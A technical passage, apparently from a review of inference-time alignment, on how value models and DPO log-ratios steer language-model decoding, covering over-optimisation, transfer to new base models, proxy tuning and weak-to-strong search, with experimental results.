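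Two independently drawn candidates would typically differ by √2 times as much, about 0.05 for tokens and 0.27 for chunks. If the value model's estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would rank two tokens that differ by 0.05 correctly only 64% of the time, but two chunks that differ by 0.27 correctly 97% of the time.

Accuracy can be higher than this in practice, because estimates for neighbouring prefixes come from nearly the same input and share much of their error. If this sharing reduces the error in the difference from 0.14 to 0.05, the accuracy for tokens rises to 84%. Tokenwise guidance therefore depends on the error in the difference between candidates, which an ordinary regression loss doesn't measure separately.

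Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, measured how much single tokens matter in mathematical reasoning. They took 500 problems that Qwen3 1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts and chose one position in each solution, nearly always from the 5% of positions where the model was most uncertain about the next token. For every candidate token with a probability of at least 1%, they had the model write 128 continuations and counted the correct answers. The success rates of the best and worst candidates differed by an average of 7.3 percentage points.

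Part of that gap is sampling noise. At a true success rate of 50%, an estimate from 128 continuations has a standard error of 4.4 points, and the best and worst of five equally good candidates would differ by about 10 points by chance alone. The noise is smaller when success is very likely or very unlikely. Yang and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations in which all candidates at a position were equally good, and none showed as much variation as the data. The choice of token therefore does affect the success rate, but the true average gap is probably well below 7.3 points, even at these uncertain positions.

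They then trained linear probes, very small explicit value models that take a few of the language model's internal numbers as input, to predict how each candidate compared with the average at its position. On pairs of candidates that differed by at least 8 points, the best probe in the main comparison scored 58.7, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The language model's own probabilities scored 50.9. Choosing the token the probe scored highest lost 3.2 points of success compared with the best candidate, only slightly less than the 3.6 points lost by choosing at random.

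Such a weak signal can still help when a decoder uses it repeatedly. When a similar probe chose the token at up to 64 uncertain positions per solution, accuracy on 100 new problems rose from 50.2% to 54.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.6 to 8.3 points. Choosing at random among the same plausible tokens gave 51.8%, so the probe's contribution may be smaller than the full gain.

The usual training loss, which *Controlled Decoding* uses, pulls the scores for all prefixes of a response towards the same final reward, and this can make small differences harder to detect. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* found that scores from value models trained this way varied noticeably only over the first few tokens of a response and were nearly constant after that. Some flattening is correct, since a response's expected reward may be largely settled early on. But the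 scores also changed little in response to deliberate damage. In a test that inserted a grammatical but empty sentence into chat responses, a Qwen3 1.7B value model trained with the usual loss scored the sentence 1.0 standard deviations below the surrounding text, compared with 2.4 for one trained with the averaged loss. For a repeated sentence, the figures were 0.7 and 1.8.

A log-ratio may avoid some of this trouble because it scores the choice of a token directly. A decoder with a scalar value model has to compare two separate estimates, each of which may be much larger than their difference. This advantage is also inferred, and it disappears if the tuned policy's token scores are noisy.

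Noisy values can still be useful for guidance if the operator adjusts how much weight they get. *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (2022) tested value models of varying quality in two search methods. After a small search for the best settings, even noisy value models improved on decoding by likelihood alone. When the values were random, the chosen settings gave them no weight, so guidance did no harm.

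### Over-optimisation

A decoder that picks high-scoring candidates tends to pick ones whose scores are too high. If several candidates are equally good and the value model's errors are normally distributed, the top-scoring of four candidates is overestimated by an average of about 1.0 standard deviations, the top of ten by about 1.5, and the top of 100 by about 2.5. A wider search finds better candidates when they exist, but it also overestimates its choice by more. This happens with both kinds of value model, although the errors that raise scores differ between them.

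Rafailov and colleagues observed it in a beam search over a DPO model. Their search kept the unfinished summaries with the highest probability under the tuned policy, without a separate value model. In theory this is already a search for reward. For an optimal policy, adding up the rewards so far, β times the reference policy's log-probabilities and the value of the current prefix gives

V(x) + β · log π_opt(tokens so far | x).

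The prompt's value, V(x), is the same for every candidate, so the most probable text under the tuned policy also has the highest total. In the toy film review, the total for "moving" is 0.5 · log 0.3 + 0.95, or about 0.35. Calculating it as 0.64 + 0.5 · log 0.56 gives the same number.

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries with three values of β and had GPT-4 compare its summaries of 256 posts with summaries people had preferred. Keeping five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over a single beam. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the extra length as a sign of over-optimisation. The formula alone doesn't explain the extra length, because every added token lowers a text's log-probability, so the cause must be the learned probabilities or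 the way the search compares texts of different lengths.

They suggest that letting another model propose the text and using the DPO model only to rank it could limit such failures. Chunk-level search with a frozen base model already works this way.

### When preferred responses become less likely

DPO can lower the probability of responses that annotators preferred. Its loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can improve even when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-ratio falls more.

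Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before training. The log-ratios of those responses can then be expected to fall, because the average log-ratio of the reference policy's own text becomes negative during training. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped this fine-tuning in their summarisation experiment, the log-ratios of the preferred summaries showed little trend and stayed above zero.

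When preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses gain it. The table gives an invented example with three possible responses, one of which appears in no training pair.

| Response | Reference probability | Tuned probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Rejected | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.10 |
| Never compared | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 |

The margin between the preferred and rejected responses has grown from 0 to 0.92, so the DPO loss has fallen. But a decoder using these log-ratios would favour the third response most, although no annotator has judged it. Rafailov and colleagues warn that moving probability from the training data to such extrapolated responses could cause overfitting.

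When an implicit model lowers the probability of all candidates equally, the decrease cancels once the decoder normalises. Its signal becomes misleading when bad text gains the lost probability, and the training loss doesn't measure this because it compares only the responses in the data. An explicit model can raise one response's score without lowering another's, but nothing in its loss prevents it from overrating unfamiliar text either.

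### Stronger guidance, larger errors

Raising λ amplifies errors along with the signal. If a value model overrates a token by 0.1, that error multiplies the token's probability by 1.1 at λ = 1 and by 2.7 at λ = 10 under tokenwise guidance. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, stronger guidance at every token clearly lowered the quality of the AlpacaEval responses from Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, as scored by a separate reward model. Steering only the uncertain tokens allowed stronger guidance with better results.

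The paper attributes the damage to noisy values and to conflict between the value model and the base model. The pattern also resembles over-optimisation, in which the guiding model's scores keep rising while independent scores fall. Plotting both scores against λ would help distinguish over-optimisation from guidance that produces incoherent text.

Image generators show a similar failure. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) studies diffusion and flow models, which turn random noise into an output through many small steps. Stronger guidance can make these models produce unrealistic outputs with high rewards. The paper proves that this can happen even in simple Gaussian cases, because most implementations estimate the guidance from a limited number of samples, whereas researchers had previously blamed complicated reward functions or biases from training. It proposes a schedule that damps the reward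 during generation. Guidance estimated from limited samples also can't correctly weigh distant groups of high-reward outputs, so the paper uses best-of-N sampling to choose between them. The proofs show that inaccurate guidance can cause over-optimisation even when the reward is simple, though they don't cover language models, where the decoder chooses among separate tokens.

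## Can a value model steer a model it was not trained with?

A value model can often steer a new base model, even though its scores reflect how a different model would finish the text. This is useful because a small value model takes little compute to train, while a large base model may take too much to tune or be available only through a company's API. Developers also replace their base models from time to time, and Mudgal and colleagues tested transfer partly to find out how often these changes would require retraining the value model.

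### When is log-ratio guidance exact?

Log-ratio guidance is exact when the base model is the reference policy and λ = 1, but it then only reproduces the tuned policy. *PoEM* explains that multiplying the log-ratio by λ is equivalent to training with a KL penalty of β/λ if probabilities are normalised over whole responses. The decoder instead normalises at every token, which gives a different distribution when λ is not 1.

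This explains the earlier result for the safe token A and the risky token B, where doubling the log-ratios made the decoder pick A 5% of the time instead of the optimal 1%. Doubling gives A a weight of 0.07 and B a weight of 1.32. It also raises the total weight of the endings after B to 4.35, while the total after A stays at 1. Over whole responses, B therefore has a weight of 1.32 · 4.35 = 5.73. The tokenwise decoder removes the factor of 4.35 when it normalises the endings after B. In general, the tokenwise and whole-response distributions agree only if the product of these normalisers is the same for every response.

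A new base model introduces another error. For a perfectly tuned policy, β times the log-ratio of a finished response equals its reward minus a constant for the prompt, whichever model wrote the response. Applying the log-ratio to whole responses would therefore give the correct target distribution for any base model. Applying it to prefixes may not, because the log-ratio of a prefix depends on the endings that the reference policy would write, and the new base model may write different ones.

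Suppose a new base model also starts the film review with "long" 70% of the time, but follows "long" with praise 90% of the time and "moving" with praise 20% of the time. Without steering, 69% of its reviews are positive, and the target for β = 0.5 is 94%. The old log-ratios still raise the probability of "moving", from 30% to 56%. They also make praise more likely after either word, so the share of positive reviews rises to 80%. It would have reached 88% if the decoder had not changed the probabilities of the first word.

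Few real models would reverse the order of the two words like this. If the new model's endings raised every candidate's soft-optimal value by the same amount, the change would cancel when the decoder normalises.

### How well do combined log-ratios predict a trained model?

*PoEM* tests the effect of tokenwise normalisation separately from the effect of a new base model. The researchers trained policies on different rewards, all from the same reference policy, and summed their weighted log-ratios to predict the policy that training on a combined reward would produce. They then trained that policy and compared it with the prediction.

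For three combined rewards, they reweighted the decoder's samples to approximate normalising over whole responses instead of token by token. The KL divergence between the whole-response and tokenwise distributions ranged from 0.62 to 2.72 per 96-token response, and was largest when the combination included eight policies. Yet the average reward changed by at most 0.03 standard deviations. In all six settings, the whole-response distribution was also further from the trained policy than the tokenwise distribution was. The estimates for eight policies are rough, because the reweighting left the equivalent of only 7 to 13 independent samples per prompt. Still, tokenwise normalisation doesn't seem to be limiting the method here.

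The predictions were often close to the trained policies. On maths problems, with rewards for correct answers and for short solutions, they came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's accuracy and 15 tokens of its average length, while the best single policy was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens. When the rewards came from reward models, the combinations achieved 78% to 108% of the trained policy's gain in reward.

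For simple computed rewards, such as readability or vocabulary diversity, λ = 1 was too weak because the log-ratios of policies trained on unrelated rewards partly cancel in a weighted average. After the researchers raised λ, the combinations recovered 83% to 100% of the gain.

But a similar reward doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. When policies were trained by DPO, the prediction was closer than the reference policy to the trained policy for only 13 of 32 combined rewards, compared with all 43 when policies were trained by reinforcement learning on their own samples. The researchers suspect that DPO's offline training on fixed responses causes the difference.

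The method can also predict the result of training on a reward that isn't a sum of the old ones. The researchers first check how much of the new reward's variation the existing log-ratios explain on sample responses. Of the 23 predictions that passed this check, 3 recovered less than half the reward gain and were no closer to the trained policy than the reference policy was. Of the 27 that didn't pass, 15 failed in both ways.

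These experiments support combining log-ratios, but they don't test whether a log-ratio transfers to another model, because the base model was always the reference policy. Most used a reference policy with 0.6 billion parameters.

### Steering a large model with a small pair

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) tests this kind of transfer with a method called emulated fine-tuning. The method adds the log-ratio between a small tuned policy and its reference policy to the log-probabilities of a large untuned model, with λ = 1. The large model is meant to supply knowledge, and the small pair is meant to supply the behaviour learned in tuning. In the paper's example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model names a place but gets the city wrong, while the large untuned model has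 the facts but doesn't reliably answer the question. The combined model gives the correct city.

The tests covered three model families, Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, with small models of 7B parameters and large ones of 65B to 180B. GPT-4 judged the responses to 256 dialogue prompts and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. On average, steering the large untuned model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large one. The improvement in helpfulness was smaller. When a pair of large models steered a small model, helpfulness improved more than accuracy.

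GPT-4 is an imperfect judge of facts. It agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether a response contained an error, although it was right in 77% of the disagreements the researchers examined.

We can also write the rule as the small tuned policy multiplied by the ratio of the large untuned model's probabilities to the small untuned model's. This ratio can be extremely large for tokens the small untuned model gives almost no probability. Mitchell and colleagues therefore tried setting it to 1 for tokens outside the small tuned policy's most likely 95%. Factual errors fell only from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, and stricter cut-offs increased them, so extreme ratios did little harm in this test.

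The small tuned policy agrees with the steered model on most tokens, so it can speed up decoding by drafting several tokens at once. The two untuned models then check these tokens in parallel. With Llama 2, drafts of eight tokens raised the speed on the Reddit questions from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the text.

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) used the same rule and compared the result with direct tuning on standard tests. The table shows the scores for Llama 2 70B, in percent. The guide was always a 7B pair, and its tuned policy is in brackets.

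| Test | Untuned 70B | Tuned 7B alone | Steered 70B | Tuned 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (Chat) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| TruthfulQA, misleading questions (Chat) | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| GSM8K maths (Chat) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| GSM8K maths (tuned on GSM8K) | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
| TriviaQA (tuned on TriviaQA) | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| CodexEval programming (Code Llama) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
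| DS-1000 programming (Code Llama) | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

With the Chat pair, steering closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 70B models, averaged over five measures. The results varied widely between measures. The steered model did better than the tuned one on open-ended TruthfulQA questions, but closed only 53% of the gap in maths.

The untuned model is also an easy baseline to beat. On open-ended instructions, the tuned 7B model alone would close 91% of the gap. Steering the 70B model added 4 to 13 points over running the tuned 7B model alone on the first five rows, but little or nothing in programming. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger model's general training adds little once the small model has specialised in code.

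On TruthfulQA with a 13B base model, raising the guidance strength λ from 0.2 to 2 made answers steadily more truthful, but answers were most informative at λ = 0.4. A likely reason is that strong guidance also amplified the tuned policy's tendency to decline to answer.

In a final test, Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5, whose interface gave the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens. They therefore used multiple-choice questions about recent news, which can be answered with a single letter. They trained Llama 2 7B on articles retrieved for these questions and used the log-ratio to reweight GPT-3.5's choices. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the trained 7B model scored only 37.2% alone. The weaker model gave GPT-3.5 useful information, but the test didn't require GPT-3.5 to write any text.

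### Ranking a stronger model's text

The weak-to-strong search of Zhou and colleagues uses the log-ratio between two small models only to rank chunks of text, so the small models can also guide models with other vocabularies. The small models define the reward, and the new base model defines what counts as a departure from normal text, whereas a single reference policy usually has both roles.

The experiments used two published 7B pairs, Zephyr and Tulu 2, each consisting of a model before and after DPO. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. Best-of-N uses the same log-ratio to choose among finished responses, with N set to the number of samples the search considers per round.

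| Base model | Unsteered | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

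The win rates have standard errors of up to about 1.7 points, so the smaller gains are individually uncertain. But the search did better than both alternatives in all ten comparisons. For GPT-3.5 with the Zephyr pair, best-of-N alone gained 3.6 of the 4.1 points. This fits the theory, since the log-ratio of a finished response doesn't depend on which model generated it. It also fits the use of long, 100-token chunks, which left the search few chances to intervene.

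The guides were weak models. Tuned Zephyr had a win rate of 13.2%. Tuned Tulu had a win rate of 9.5%, barely above its 9.0% before DPO, yet the Tulu pair raised Llama 3 70B's win rate by 4.7 points. A model's own win rate is evidently a poor predictor of how well its log-ratio ranks a stronger model's text.

Tokenwise guidance with the same pairs barely helped. Even with the best of four guidance strengths, the win rate of Llama 2 70B Chat fell from 16.2% to 15.5% with the Zephyr pair and rose to 16.6% with the Tulu pair. The large gains in proxy tuning came from base models that had never learned to follow instructions. Chat models already have most of what the pair's tuning would add, which may be why changing their token probabilities had so little effect.

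Zhou and colleagues also used a pair of the smallest GPT-2 models to steer Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. On summaries of Reddit posts, the search nearly matched tuning the larger models directly. The researchers left open whether the method works for reasoning and coding, where answers can be right or wrong.

### Training the large model on guided text

Developers who can tune the large model have another option. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses a small pair's log-ratio to generate training data, so the finished model needs no guide. The small tuned policy writes the responses, with each token scored by

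log π_tuned(z | h) − (1 − α) · log π_ref(z | h),

where α is between 0 and 1. For α above zero, this ranks tokens in the same order as steering the reference policy with λ = 1/α. The decoder also excludes any token that the tuned policy considers far less likely than its top choice.

The large model first learns to reproduce these responses. It then trains with DPO, which treats them as preferred and the large model's own responses as rejected. The table shows length-corrected win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2 with 3B guides.

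| Training data for the large model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 28.1 |
| Ordinary responses from the tuned 3B model | 33.0 | 28.7 |
| Log-ratio responses, first stage only | 38.7 | 33.7 |
| Log-ratio responses, both stages | 43.0 | 38.3 |

The second and third rows both use supervised training on text from the same small model, so the difference between them shows the effect of the log-ratio, which added 5.7 points for Qwen and 5.0 for Llama. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.5 (λ between 2 and about 3.3) worked best. After both stages, scores on each of seven general tests, including tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, changed by less than one point.

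For a 7B model, data from a weaker 1.5B guide gave smaller gains than data from another 7B model. This method avoids the mismatch between the guide and a new base model during decoding, but the large model still learns from text that a small model wrote.

### Moving an explicit value model

Mudgal and colleagues trained their CD-Q value model with PaLM 2-XXS as the base model, then used it to steer other base models without retraining it. They used PaLM 2-S when the reward was response length and PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness and harmlessness. In both cases, CD-Q did about as well as best-of-N sampling, the strongest alternative. On helpfulness and harmlessness, this was an improvement over PaLM 2-XXS, where CD-Q had fallen short of best-of-N.

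The evidence is narrow because each reward was tested with only one new base model, and these models are all from the same family. Response length is also a favourable case for transfer, since if a new model writes longer responses from every prefix, the values of all candidates rise together and their order stays the same.

Two earlier results give some further support. CD-Q also worked on the DPO copy of PaLM 2-XXS, and the explicit value models in integrated value guidance ranked chunks well for models that hadn't generated the value models' training text.

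### What each kind assumes about the new base model

Steering a new model with an explicit value model trained on the old base model's responses assumes that the new model would finish each candidate about as well as the old one, or at least that the differences between candidates would stay the same. In the film review where the new model reverses the prospects of "long" and "moving", old base-policy values with λ = 2 raise the share of praise to 77%, compared with 80% for the log-ratio. Both methods favour the wrong first word because they reflect how the old model would finish the review.

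A more realistic problem arises when the new model is much more capable than the original. Suppose a small model solves a maths problem 30% of the time when it tries cases and 10% of the time when it uses algebra, while a large model succeeds 40% and 90% of the time. A value model trained on the small model's completions would steer the large model away from algebra. The log-ratio between a small tuned model and its reference model would do the same, because the soft-optimal value is higher for the approach that works more often for the reference model.

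Steering with the log-ratio also depends on the change made by tuning being useful to the new model, which is more likely if that model hasn't already had similar training. An explicit value model doesn't compare a model before and after tuning, but it can still score text inaccurately when the text is unlike its training data.

Explicit and implicit value models also differ in how developers can correct a mismatch. Developers can retrain an explicit value model on the new base model's responses with the CD-FUDGE loss, even if that base model is closed, as long as its owner permits this. For an implicit one, they would have to tune the new model to get a log-ratio that reflects how it ends its responses, and they wanted to avoid that tuning.
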